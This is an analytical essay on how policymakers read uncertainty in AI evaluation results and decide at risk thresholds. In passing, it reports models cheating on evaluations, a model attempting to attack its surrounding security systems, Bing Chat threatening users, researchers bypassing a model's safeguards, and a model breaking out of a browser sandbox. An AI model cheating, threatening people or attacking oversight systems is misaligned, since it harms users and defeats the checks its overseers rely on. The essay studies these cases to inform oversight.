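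Finding enough officials would be difficult. The sample sizes here assume that second answers within each group have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, which is only a guess. The study would need about 50 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the 8-point gap between the two results. If officials notice precision but respond to it half as much as they should, the study would need about 210 per group to distinguish them reliably from perfect Bayesians. At the 2% response rate of the legislators' survey, three groups of that size would require more than 30,000 invitations, over four times the number of state legislators in the country. Recruiting through workshops and training courses for government staff would be more practical. If a third of those invited took part, as at the development banks' workshops, about 1,900 invitations would be enough.

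A study of how officials respond to AI test results should use real results, because an official who sees an invented figure about a dangerous capability might repeat it to colleagues before anyone corrects it. The testers could run a model 100 times, show some officials the success count for all 100 runs and others the count for a batch of ten runs with the same success rate, and give everyone the complete results at the end.

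A second version could cover uncertainty unrelated to the number of attempts. Some officials would see only METR's usual time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, with its interval. Others would also learn how much the estimate rises under the other rules for scoring cheating. If the second group did not become less certain, that would suggest officials overlook this kind of uncertainty even when a report describes it.

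It would also help to ask the officials what they would recommend and to contact them again a few months later. The number an official gives two minutes after reading a result may not be the one she has in mind when she next advises a minister.

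## How the form in which a range is given changes what readers conclude

In AISI's April test, Mythos Preview took over a simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts. An adviser could tell a minister that the model "may well" succeed, that it succeeds 30% of the time, or that its success rate is between 7% and 65%. She could also draw the interval on a chart or list the ten attempts. These are all fair descriptions, but readers tend to draw different conclusions from them. Nearly all the evidence for this comes from climate forecasts, official statistics and invented games, so it is a better guide to the mistakes that readers of AI evaluations could make than to how often they make them.

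### Words

Many official bodies express probabilities in words and publish a table that defines each word, but the tables differ. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* compares three of them. "Likely" means 66% to 100% to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), 66% to 90% to the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), and 60% to 90% to NATO. Of these three definitions, only the IPCC's includes a 95% chance.

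Most readers don't follow the tables anyway. In 2014, the psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues published a study of how about 10,000 people in 24 countries interpreted the IPCC's terms. Only 27% interpreted them as the IPCC does, according to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*. When people also saw the numbers, this rose to 40%, but most still misread a term whose definition they had just seen.

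Where the numbers appear matters. EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, which reviews Budescu's work, reports that a separate conversion table helped only slightly. People gave the terms overlapping meanings and sometimes ranked them in the wrong order. They also underestimated the high probabilities and overestimated the low ones.

This pull towards the middle makes different risks look more alike than they are. Suppose a report says it is "very unlikely" (at most 10%) that one model could help an amateur make a weapon, and "very likely" (at least 90%) that another could. A reader who takes these to mean 25% and 70% will worry too much about the first model and too little about the second.

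*Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* helps to explain why nobody notices these misunderstandings. Each person uses a word fairly consistently, but people differ from each other. One person may always take "likely" to mean at least 50% and another at least 75%, so the word seems clear to both. According to *Verbal probabilities*, interpretations also depend on how severe or memorable the consequences are, so "likely" may suggest one number in a sentence about coding errors and another in a sentence about pathogens. Interpretations vary with language and culture too. *Lost in translation?* found that Chinese readers strayed much further from the IPCC's definitions than British readers did.

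N. H. Ravindranath, who helped draft an IPCC summary, thought policymakers understood these terms better than other readers do. He told Verma, Howgego and Padma that policymakers from 195 countries had understood the terms and that none had seriously objected. This is weak evidence, because a delegate who thinks "likely" means 55% would not know there was anything to object to.

Organisations have reasons for preferring words. Numbers can suggest more precision than the evidence supports, and a forecaster with only a rough idea may feel "likely" is more honest than "72%". Budescu suggested a compromise in a note for the IPCC's (2016) Oslo meeting on communication. Each word would have a default range, such as 60% to 85% for "likely", which authors could narrow when they knew more, as in "Likely (65%–75%)". Many statements about AI risk are further from this format than the IPCC's. For example,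 none of the three scales includes "We could not rule it out", the phrase developers used about biological weapons.

### Numeric ranges

Organisations that publish statistics often worry that people will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people in total and a fifth on the BBC News website with 1,531.

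In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers or global temperatures. Some of the unemployment group read only that 1,484,000 people in the UK were out of work. Others also saw a range, "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000", and a third set saw the figure with a statement that there was some uncertainty and it could be somewhat higher or lower. Across all three topics, trust in the number averaged 4.52 out of 7 with no mention of uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the verbal statement.

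The table pools the four online experiments. The effects are in standard deviations of people's answers.

| What people saw besides the estimate | Change in trust in the number | Change in trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| Numeric range | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| Verbal statement of uncertainty | −0.55 | −0.21 |

If the answers follow bell curves, an effect of 0.15 means there is about a 54% chance that a randomly chosen person who saw the range would trust the number less than a randomly chosen person who didn't. With no effect, the chance would be 50%. For the verbal statement, it would be about 65%.

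Van der Bles and colleagues point out that it is reasonable to trust a number slightly less on learning that it is uncertain. The verbal statement probably reduces trust more because it puts no limit on the error. "Could be somewhat higher or lower" might mean 1% or 30%. Adding only the word "estimated" or "around" did not reduce trust, but it did not make people think the number was uncertain either.

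Small differences in notation may also matter. In the third experiment, "116,000 (range between 17,000 and 215,000)" hardly affected trust in the number, while "116,000 (±99,000)" reduced it by about half a point, although both give the same range. The ± version did not significantly reduce trust in the fourth experiment, so the earlier drop could be due to chance.

The BBC experiment used a real article about unemployment. Some readers saw a rate of 3.9%, some saw "an estimated 3.9%", and some saw "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Those who saw the range thought the figure was a little less certain, but trusted it and the statisticians behind it about as much as the others did.

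Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues repeated the test early in the COVID-19 pandemic with 10,519 people in 12 countries (*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, 2023). Participants read that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Adding "range between 10% and 34%" lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points out of 7 and had no significant effect on trust in the source. A verbal statement of uncertainty lowered trust in the number by 0.26 points and trust in the source by 0.12. In a second study, with 2,309 people in the UK, a range had no significant effect on trust whether the statistic described current deaths or forecast future ones.

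The replications make it fairly safe to say that giving a range reduces trust only slightly. But trust could hold up because people hardly notice the range. In the UK study, people who saw a forecast of 591 deaths a day with a range of 371 to 1,081 thought it no less certain than people who saw only the 591. In one of the 2020 experiments, some people saw a range half as wide as the original and others saw one twice as wide, but the width had no significant effect on how uncertain they thought the number was.

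The results on trust also don't show whether people understood the range, because none of these experiments asked what people concluded from it, such as whether unemployment had really risen. They do show that an organisation can publish a range without much harm to its reputation, so fear of that harm is not a good reason to leave the range out.

### Climate negotiators in Paris

One experiment did measure what readers concluded, and its participants were more like the officials who govern AI. *COP21 Climate Negotiators' Responses to Climate Model Forecasts* (Bosetti, Weber and colleagues, 2017) reports interviews with 217 people representing more than 100 countries at the 2015 UN climate conference. About half were negotiators, including eight heads of delegation, and the rest were other policymakers.

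Participants first gave probabilities for four levels of warming by 2100: under 2°C, 2–3°C, 3–4°C and over 4°C. The interviewers then showed them a path for future emissions and the warming that 30 climate models projected for it, and asked for probabilities on the assumption that emissions followed that path. Each participant saw one of three charts:

- a box covering the central 90% of the projections, with a line at the mean;
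- the same box, plus a dot for each model whose projection fell outside it;
- the same box, plus a dot for every model.

In Bosetti and colleagues' study, about 19% of participants adopted the models' forecast almost exactly, 61% moved towards it, and 18% changed none of their four probabilities. On a scale where 0 means two sets of probabilities are identical, participants began on average 0.41 from the forecast and ended 0.32 from it, closing only about a fifth of the gap.

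The chart with a dot for every model seems to have made people 12 to 19 percentage points more likely, depending on the analysis, to move their answers closer to the forecast for a given level of warming. The chart that showed only the outlying models made no difference. But this measure counts a tiny move towards the forecast the same as a large one. When Bosetti and colleagues measured the overall distance between people's answers and the forecast, the advantage of the full set of dots was not statistically significant. The finding is promising, but it does not establish that showing every model corrects underreaction.

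It is also unclear whether participants underreacted. Bosetti and colleagues argue that anyone without special knowledge should have adopted the forecast. That would be right if the spread of the 30 models were a good estimate of the probabilities, but the models could share a mistake that puts them all too high or too low. Participants may also have answered a different question from the one asked, by allowing for doubt that emissions would follow the path. Negotiators moved less than the other policymakers, perhaps because they were reluctant to contradict their country's position. Only 18% of participants gave first answers that added up to 100%, so the researchers had to rescale the rest.

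Bosetti and colleagues repeated the experiment with 113 business students in a simulated climate negotiation. The students began with similar beliefs but moved closer to the forecast, and the chart they saw made no difference. A designer who had tested the charts only on students would have concluded that the choice of chart didn't matter. This is a problem for most research on graphics, which relies on online workers.

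An AI evaluation could use something like the full set of dots. METR's three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, one for each way of scoring the cheating, would appear as dots at 11, 71 and over 270 hours. Nobody has tested whether officials would use such a chart well. They might treat the three dots as equally plausible, or assume the true value lies between the lowest and the highest.

### Error bars

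An error bar is a line drawn above and below an estimate to show a range, but readers often can't tell which range. *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects* (Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman, 2020) cites a review of articles in *Nature Methods*. The bars showed the standard error of an average in 49% of cases and the standard deviation, which describes how much individual results vary, in 42%. In another 5%, the range was unspecified.

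The two can differ greatly. Hofman and colleagues asked online participants to imagine a contest in which two equally skilled players slide boulders across ice for a prize of 250 "Ice Dollars". Participants could rent a special boulder that slid 104 metres on average, compared with 100 for the standard one. Individual slides had a standard deviation of 15.3 metres, so the special boulder would win only about 57% of the time.

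Some participants saw 95% confidence intervals for the average distances, based on 1,000 slides each. These were about 2 metres wide and did not overlap. Others saw 95% prediction intervals, which cover 95% of individual slides and were about 60 metres wide. On average, people who saw the confidence intervals thought the special boulder would win 86% of the time, while those who saw the prediction intervals said 67%. Both estimates were too high, but the second was much closer to the true rate.

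A second experiment added two charts. One showed the confidence intervals on the wider axis used for the prediction intervals, and the other was an animation of individual slides. The table shows how much people offered to rent the special boulder.

| What people saw | Average offer (Ice Dollars) |
|---|---|
| Confidence intervals | 88 |
| Confidence intervals on a wider axis | 70 |
| Prediction intervals | 52 |
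| Animated individual slides | 49 |
| What the boulder was worth on average | 17.5 |

Readers can mistake certainty about an average for certainty about each case. Explaining both kinds of interval in the caption reduced this error but did not eliminate it. In *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*, Zhang, Heck and colleagues found the same confusion among experts in three randomised experiments.

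Hofman and colleagues note that policymakers may care more about averages than an athlete choosing a boulder does. A confidence interval for the average effect may be right for a minister deciding whether AI tutors raise exam results nationally. For dangerous capabilities, the unusual cases often matter more. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in AISI's simulated attack, but it completed all 32 in 3 of its 10 attempts. With thousands of attempts, AISI could make the confidence interval around that average very narrow, and a reader might conclude that the model nearly always stops about two-thirds of the way through.

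Some readers also make too much of where an error bar ends, assuming that every value inside it is equally probable and that values outside it are impossible. For a bell curve, a value at the edge of a 95% interval is only about a seventh as probable as one in the middle, and there is still a 5% chance that the true value lies outside the interval.

The biology trial shows how much this can matter. Its pooled estimate was 1.4, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. A reader who spread her probability evenly over that interval would put the chance that AI at least doubles novices' success at 33%. The estimate implies about 13% if its errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. She would also think a tripling impossible, but it has about a 1% chance, which may be worth worrying about for a harm as serious as a new virus.

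Another common mistake, even among scientists, is to conclude that two results don't really differ whenever their error bars overlap. *Can visualization alleviate dichotomous thinking?* (2020) studies a related problem called the "cliff effect", a sudden drop in readers' confidence when a result falls just short of statistical significance. Their confidence should change gradually, because the evidence just above and just below the threshold is nearly identical.

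### Full distributions

A chart can avoid a hard edge by showing the whole distribution. A density plot is a curve that is highest above the most probable values, and a gradient plot shades those values darkest. A quantile dotplot divides the probability into equal dots that the reader can count. With 20 dots for the biology trial, each representing a 5% probability, about three would fall below 1, where AI makes novices less successful, and two or three would fall above 2.

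*Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions* (Kale, Kay and Hullman, 2020) tested intervals, density plots, quantile dotplots and animated outcomes on online workers, both with and without the mean marked. Marking the mean slightly biased both people's estimates of an effect and their decisions, probably because readers look at the distance between the two means being compared and ignore the spread around them. This is a problem for report writers because a busy official usually wants the single best estimate and will look for it first.

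More detailed charts don't always help readers. *Visual Belief Elicitation Reduces the Incidence of False Discovery* (2023) describes an experiment in which a chart that showed the uncertainty in its predictions did not make people's inferences noticeably more accurate than the other charts did. The researchers thought participants might have struggled to read the intervals.

A smooth curve can also look more complete than it is. A density plot of Sol's time horizon under METR's usual scoring rule would leave out the results under the other two, just as the interval does.

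### Frequencies and simulated outcomes

Many people reason better about "1 out of 10" than about "10%". Hofman and colleagues cite studies that found an advantage for frequencies in tasks ranging from Bayesian reasoning to judging health risks. In the earlier example of a test for dangerous models, most people would find it easier to count 80 genuine alarms out of 152 than to multiply odds.

Frequencies can mislead when a reader cannot tell a count from a rate. "The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts" gives the result of a small experiment, while "the model succeeds 3 times in 10" states a long-run success rate, which ten attempts cannot establish. An adviser who shortens a report could easily turn the first sentence into the second.

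A hypothetical outcome plot shows frequencies through animation. Each frame shows one random draw from the distribution, so viewers don't have to imagine how the results vary. In the boulder experiment, each frame showed one slide with each boulder, and viewers could estimate the chance of winning by watching how often the special boulder went further. Their judgements were about as good as those of people who saw prediction intervals. In earlier research, such animations led to more accurate estimates than error bars did.

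The animation requires patience, though. Hofman and colleagues' version ran at 2.5 frames a second, so someone who watched for 8 seconds saw 20 slides. The standard error of a success rate estimated from 20 slides is

√(0.57 × 0.43 / 20) ≈ 0.11

Someone who watches 20 frames could easily see the special boulder win 9 times or 14 times, and would have to watch for nearly two minutes to reduce the standard error to 3 percentage points. The problem is worse for rare events. If one frame in 100 showed a disaster, a viewer would have an 82% chance of not seeing it in 20 frames. For small risks, a fixed picture of 1,000 cases with 10 coloured red would be safer, and it would also work on paper.

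### Manski's case against "incredible certitude"

All the formats so far are for writers who want to show the range. The economist Charles Manski, in *Forming COVID-19 Policy Under Uncertainty*, argues for reporting it openly, as he has throughout his career. He calls exact predictions "incredible certitude" when they rest on assumptions nobody has good reason to believe. One of his standard examples is the Congressional Budget Office, which gives Congress a single figure for a bill's ten-year cost even when nobody can predict how people will respond to the bill.

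He starts from the fact that every prediction combines data with assumptions. Stronger assumptions produce a narrower range but are less likely to be true. In a made-up evaluation of 10,000 attempts, a model cheated in 2,000 and succeeded honestly in 4,000 of the other 8,000. Evaluators who discard the cheating attempts get a success rate of 50%, with a sampling interval of about 49% to 51%. That result is valid only if the model, without cheating, would have succeeded at the same rate in the discarded attempts. Without that assumption, it might have succeeded in none of them or all of them, so its true success rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%, and running more attempts would not narrow that range.

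Manski proposes that analysts report the wide range first and then show how each assumption narrows it. A reader could then see which assumption narrows the range most and decide whether to accept it. Otherwise, analysts who make different assumptions can publish precise but contradictory numbers, and officials cannot tell that the disagreement comes from the assumptions and not the data.

He made a similar complaint about COVID-19, writing that everyone acknowledged in general terms that the data and models were uncertain, but few had measured how uncertain. A general caveat is easy to add, but readers can easily ignore it. It may also be the worst choice for the writer, since van der Bles and colleagues found that vague admissions of uncertainty reduce trust more than ranges do.

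Exact numbers also tend to lose their caveats before a decision is made. *Perspectives on econometric modelling to inform policy* reports interviews about a model that British governments used when they considered a minimum price for alcohol. Many interviewees thought the public debate had not conveyed the model's uncertainty, though the modellers were well aware of it. One academic did not expect ministers to say "40 fewer deaths plus or minus 35", but wanted some acknowledgement that the figures were estimates.

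### Objections to publishing ranges

There is a lot of evidence that ranges confuse people, including the experiments on error bars. *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, which reports a randomised trial on COVID-19 vaccine announcements, also says that earlier research found that ranges increased worry and reduced understanding. But giving a single number doesn't avoid the problem. *Why Authors Don't Visualize Uncertainty* (2019) argues that readers who see an estimate without a range have to imagine one, and that different readers will imagine different ranges. The evidence on confusion is therefore a better reason to test formats than to leave the range out.

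Critics also fear that people will pick whichever end of a range they like. If a report says that a model's time horizon is 5 to 40 hours, a relaxed official may remember the 5 and a worried one the 40. Researchers have partly tested this. Van der Bles and colleagues cite a study in which people's beliefs about climate change and gun laws influenced which values within a range they thought most probable. In their own experiment on immigration, which is equally divisive, people's attitudes did not change how stated uncertainty affected their trust. Both results can hold, because two people can trust a range equally and still disagree about where the true value lies within it. Adding a central estimate can limit this disagreement, though Kale and colleagues' results suggest that some readers will then look only at that estimate.

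The third fear is that giving a range weakens a warning. The evidence is mostly about trust and is mostly reassuring, though Kerr and colleagues mention a study in which giving forecast COVID-19 deaths as a range lowered people's trust in scientists. In the vaccine trial, an announcement that sounded unjustifiably certain could have benefits at first, but it did damage when people later came across conflicting information. AI evaluators face the same risk, because a second team often tests the same model and gets a different result.

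Even an official who fully trusts a warning may decide that a risk between 1% and 30% can wait until someone has measured it better. Vivalt and Coville's participants did something similar when they moved money to research, but nobody seems to have tested whether officials would put off AI safeguards in this way. Opponents of a rule may also exaggerate the uncertainty on purpose, which *Fostering trustworthy information* describes as just as irresponsible as hiding it. The paper suggests that writers help readers tell which uncertainties could affect a policy and which are mostly academic.

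Many decision-makers would still rather hear that something is safe or not safe than receive a probability. EFSA, which advises governments on food, points out that "safe" already implies some acceptable level of certainty, so if decision-makers specify that level, scientists can compare the range with it and answer yes or no.

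## Deciding at a risk threshold when the estimate is a range

Knowing how likely a model is to be dangerous isn't enough for an official to decide what to do about it, because restricting a safe model and leaving a dangerous one unrestricted rarely do equal harm.

### The cut-off

Suppose a regulator can either restrict a model or leave it alone. If she restricts a safe model, society loses K, the value of what people would have done with it. If she leaves a dangerous model alone, society loses H. To keep the sums simple, assume that correct decisions cost nothing. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous,

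expected loss from restricting = (1 − p) × K

expected loss from not restricting = p × H

She should restrict when the second loss is larger, which happens when

p > K / (K + H)

If H is nine times K, the cut-off is 10%. She should then restrict some models that are probably safe.

The range affects p. Suppose a true score above 50 on an evaluation means that a model is dangerous, and one model gets an estimate of 40 with a standard error of 8. The danger threshold is 1.25 standard errors above the estimate, so on a bell curve the probability of danger is about 11%, and she should restrict the model. If a larger test had given the same estimate with a standard error of 4, the threshold would be 2.5 standard errors away. The probability of danger would then be under 1%, so she should not restrict the model.

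A model with a higher score can warrant a milder response. A model that scores 44 with a standard error of 4 has about a 7% chance of being dangerous, so the official should leave it alone but restrict the model that scored 40 with a standard error of 8. If she saw only the two scores, she would probably do the opposite.

If the two mistakes were equally bad, the cut-off would be 50%, and she would only need to know whether the estimate was above or below 50%. The width of the range matters here because one mistake is worse than the other.

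These probabilities assume a flat prior, meaning she thought every true score equally plausible before the test. Suppose she had instead expected a score of about 30, with a standard deviation of 8. Combining that with the less precise test gives an estimate of 35 and a probability of danger under 1%, so she should not restrict. A colleague who had expected 50, with the same standard deviation, would get an estimate of 45 and a probability of 19%, and should restrict. With the more precise test, both probabilities would be below 2%.

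Nobody can measure K and H exactly either, but the regulator may not need to. At a probability of 11%, restriction is worthwhile if H is more than about 8.5 times K. It is easier to argue about whether a successful attack would be that much worse than a needless restriction than to estimate the size of each.

### When the probability is itself a range

Analysts who make different assumptions about elicitation, or start from different priors, might put the chance of danger anywhere from 2% to 12%, a range that includes the 10% cut-off. The table shows the expected loss from each choice at 2% and at 12%, with H still at 9K.

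| | If the probability is 2% | If the probability is 12% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss from restricting | 0.98K | 0.88K |
| Expected loss from not restricting | 0.18K | 1.08K |
| Regret from restricting | 0.80K | 0 |
| Regret from not restricting | 0 | 0.20K |

She could minimise her worst expected loss. That is 0.98K if she restricts the model and 1.08K if she doesn't, so she restricts it. Or she could minimise her worst regret, where regret is how much more she expects to lose than with the better choice at the same probability. Her worst regret is 0.80K if she restricts the model and 0.20K if she doesn't, so under this rule she doesn't restrict it.

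When there are only two options and the range includes the cut-off, she can minimise her worst regret by comparing the middle of the range with the cut-off. The middle here is 7%, below the 10% cut-off, so she would not restrict. If she instead minimises her worst expected loss, her choice depends almost entirely on the upper end of the range. With a lower end of 2%, she restricts as soon as the upper end passes 10.9%.

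Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave the worst-case rule a formal basis in 1989. Its defenders say it suits someone who has no good grounds for choosing one probability, especially when the harm would be severe. The statistician Leonard Savage thought an earlier version far too pessimistic. The rule also gives the most alarmed analyst a lot of power, because that analyst can reverse the decision by moving the upper end from 10% to 11%, regardless of what everyone else thinks.

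Savage suggested choosing the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the gap between an option's result and the best result available in the same circumstances. Manski has used this rule in much of his work on policy. The rule counts both the harm from restricting too little and the loss from restricting too much, but a decision-maker's preference between two options can change when a third becomes available, even if she would never choose the third. An analyst who wants to prevent restrictions can also influence the result by arguing for a lower bottom end of the risk range.

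A strict Bayesian would reject both rules and tell the regulator to settle on one probability. If she thought every value from 2% to 12% was equally likely, she would use their average, 7%, and not restrict. This approach is consistent, but it adds the assumption that the values are equally likely.

The conflict may disappear if she has more than two choices. Suppose that safeguards cost 0.2K whether or not the model is dangerous, and prevent three-quarters of the harm if it is. The expected loss with safeguards is about 0.25K at a probability of 2% and 0.47K at 12%. Safeguards are the best choice under both rules, and for any single probability from about 3% to 25%.

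### Policymakers and unknown odds

Ambiguity aversion is a dislike of unknown probabilities, and there is some direct evidence that policymakers have it. *Are Policymakers Ambiguity Averse?* (Berger and Bosetti, 2020) tested 80 people from 49 countries at the 2015 UN climate conference in Paris. Of these, 43 were negotiators, and most of the others represented campaign groups or worked in research. For each pair of urns, participants chose a colour to bet on and said which urn they would rather draw from. A correct bet paid €50, but only one participant in 50 played for real money.

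In the study, 80 policymakers could bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls or on one with 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. They had no obvious reason to think the unknown urn was worse, since anyone who suspected that it held few red balls could bet on black. The known urn was preferred by 57.5% and the unknown one by 15%, while 27.5% were indifferent. Those with a preference therefore favored the known urn by 46 to 12. But the 95% interval around the 57.5% runs from about 47% to 68%, so the study doesn't firmly establish that most policymakers are ambiguity averse. In a similar experiment with 189 university students, 70.4% preferred the known urn.

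Two more urns helped to show why. A coin flip decided whether the first held only red balls or only black ones, so the chance of winning was again even. About half the policymakers were indifferent between this urn and the 50–50 one, as they should have been. For the last urn, one expert said all the balls were red and another said they were all black. The instructions described both as experienced, with excellent track records. Of the policymakers, 51% preferred the 50–50 urn to this one, and 29% were indifferent. This is the closest the experiment comes to the situation of an official with two contradictory evaluations, although real evaluators seldom disagree so completely.

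Berger and Bosetti conclude that people avoid unknown odds because they dislike them, not simply because they get the arithmetic wrong. Their data only partly support this. Of the 41 policymakers who treated the coin-flip urn correctly, 22 still avoided the unknown mix. But of the 58 who were not indifferent to the unknown mix, 34 treated the coin-flip urn incorrectly, so confusion may explain some of their choices.

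A later experiment with 84 professional actuaries and 125 students, which Bosetti describes in *Risk Experts Are Just As Afraid of the Unknown As Everyone Else*, strengthens the conclusion. The actuaries calculate risks for a living, yet they avoided unknown odds just as much as the students did. Students who struggled with complicated probabilities tended to avoid unknown odds more, but there was no such link among the actuaries.

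Even if ambiguity aversion is a real preference, it may be a bad guide to policy. Gilboa and others argue that someone can reasonably decline to act on a single probability when she lacks the information to form one. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein reply that ambiguity aversion leads to irrational behaviour, such as avoiding information. The official in the earlier example started with a probability of 10%, and two tests of unknown quality left her with a range from 2% to 53%. If she always acts on the worst case and knows the tests will widen her range, she may prefer not to see them. *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference* (2024) notes that people now use ambiguity aversion to promote policies, so the disagreement has practical consequences.

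In climate models, ambiguity aversion usually justifies deeper cuts in emissions. Its implications for AI are less clear, because the downsides of a restriction can be as uncertain as the danger. An official who dislikes unknown odds could restrict a new model or avoid an untried restriction. The urn experiment can't show which the official would choose, because participants bet for themselves and had nothing to lose.

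### "We cannot rule it out"

Developers who add safeguards because they cannot rule out a danger, as several did in 2025, are in effect acting on the upper end of the range.

Anthropic applied a stricter standard, ASL-3, to Claude Opus 4 because the model did clearly better than its predecessor on key tests. The new deployment measures were aimed narrowly at weapons-related tasks. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, the company could remove or adjust the measures if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

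A developer that asks whether a model has crossed a risk threshold could treat it differently from one that asks whether it can be sure the model hasn't. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but added a caveat about how confidently anyone could rule this out.

OpenAI faced the second question with GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that, because of recent internal tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out the "Critical" level in its safety policy. A model reaches that level if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

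OpenAI tightened security around the model, paused internal work on it that did not meet the new requirements, and began monitoring all use of the model as an agent. It also planned to have government agencies and outside safety groups test the model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would slow until the right safeguards were in place. OpenAI did not say how likely it thought the Critical level was.

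On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model did meet the threshold. Astra had scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the material in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate expert-led work, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system. These demonstrations are more convincing than the perfect score, because a model cannot have memorised a flaw that nobody had found.

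The August decision was therefore not a false alarm by OpenAI's own judgement, but one correct alarm is little evidence of how often such alarms are right.

The main argument for the rule is that missing a dangerous model can do far more harm than delaying a safe one. With a flat prior, someone who acts whenever the upper end of a 95% interval reaches the threshold will act on a probability as low as about 2.5% that the true value exceeds it. By the cut-off formula, this makes sense if H is at least 39 times K. The rule also improves developers' incentives. If only the point estimate counted, a developer could benefit from weak elicitation, which usually makes a model look less capable. When developers have to rule out danger, a poor test leaves them with a wide range and extra safeguards, so they have a reason to pay for a better one.

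The drawback is a lot of false alarms. The table uses the invented evaluation again, where a true score above 50 means a model is dangerous. It shows how often each rule would be wrong about a safe model with a true score of 40 and a dangerous one with a true score of 52.

| Rule and standard error | Safe model restricted | Dangerous model missed |
|---|---|---|
| Act if the estimate passes 50 (error of 8) | 11% | 40% |
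| Act if the estimate passes 50 (error of 4) | 0.6% | 31% |
| Act if the 95% interval reaches 50 (error of 8) | 76% | 1.4% |
| Act if the 95% interval reaches 50 (error of 4) | 29% | 0.7% |

With the less precise test, the cautious rule restricts the safe model about 75% of the time. Halving the standard error cuts this to 29%, without increasing how often the rule misses a dangerous model.

A rule that uses the phrase "cannot rule out" also needs to state how small a probability of danger counts as ruled out. No finite test can reduce that probability to zero, so a developer that took the phrase literally would apply the safeguards to every model. In practice, someone chooses a cutoff, and if it isn't written down, the developer can change it when a launch is late.

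OpenAI did not obviously apply the same caution to its evidence on safeguards. It tested whether models would attack the surrounding security systems when given very hard or impossible tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of tests and Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but if OpenAI ran only a few tests, Astra's true rate could still be fairly high. A regulator who worries about the upper end of the estimated range for a model's capabilities should also worry about the lower end for its safeguards.

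### What false alarms cost

Some of this caution inconveniences users. OpenAI warned that Astra's safety checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work and tasks with no obvious connection to security. Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, to be surer of catching the harmful ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes this as a "safety margin" and says the company made it larger for Claude Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

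The same post describes a much more disruptive precaution. On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 came out, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it and the related Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

The evidence behind the order is in dispute. According to Anthropic, officials acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic says every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration. If so, the finding was about as likely whether or not Fable 5 was unusually dangerous, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

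Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, and the government had given a broader reason. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that, in a letter Reuters saw, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere might deploy the models. A harmless demonstration of one flaw would not rule that out. DW reports that when the controls ended, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks.

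Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Some of the disruption from the alarm will therefore last longer than the 18 days of restrictions. Without knowing how likely officials thought military misuse was, outsiders cannot say whether the order was a mistake or a reasonable response to a small chance of serious harm.

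### Is uncertainty a reason to wait?

Much of the argument about AI regulation concerns what to do while the evidence is weak. Opponents of early rules want stronger evidence first. In 2024, Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress objected to California's SB 1047, arguing that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. The investor Martin Casado argued that governments should not depart from existing rules until they understand AI's marginal risk, the risk it adds to that of existing computer systems. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against acting on speculation, and they think estimates of existential risk are too unreliable to guide policy.

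Those who want a high standard of evidence have a point. If someone claims that H is a million times K, the cut-off falls to one in a million, and no test can show that a risk is that low. Anyone who can imagine a big enough disaster could then justify almost any restriction. A high standard protects against this, and against rules that do harm because nobody understood the problem.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that too high a standard of evidence makes the evidence harder to get. Companies choose what to disclose. When Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, for example, Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes. Some harms are also easier to measure than others, and many researchers work for, or take money from, the companies that regulation would affect.

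A good record can be misleading too. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. Casper and colleagues say those successes led engineers to neglect safety warnings. By the formula for clean runs, nine successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28%.

Casper and colleagues' main historical precedent is tobacco. In 1965, a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action without "reasonably positive evidence", and cigarette companies spent decades calling for more research. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later described the demand for scientific proof as "a formula for inaction and delay". Casper and colleagues find similar tactics in the debates over acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change.

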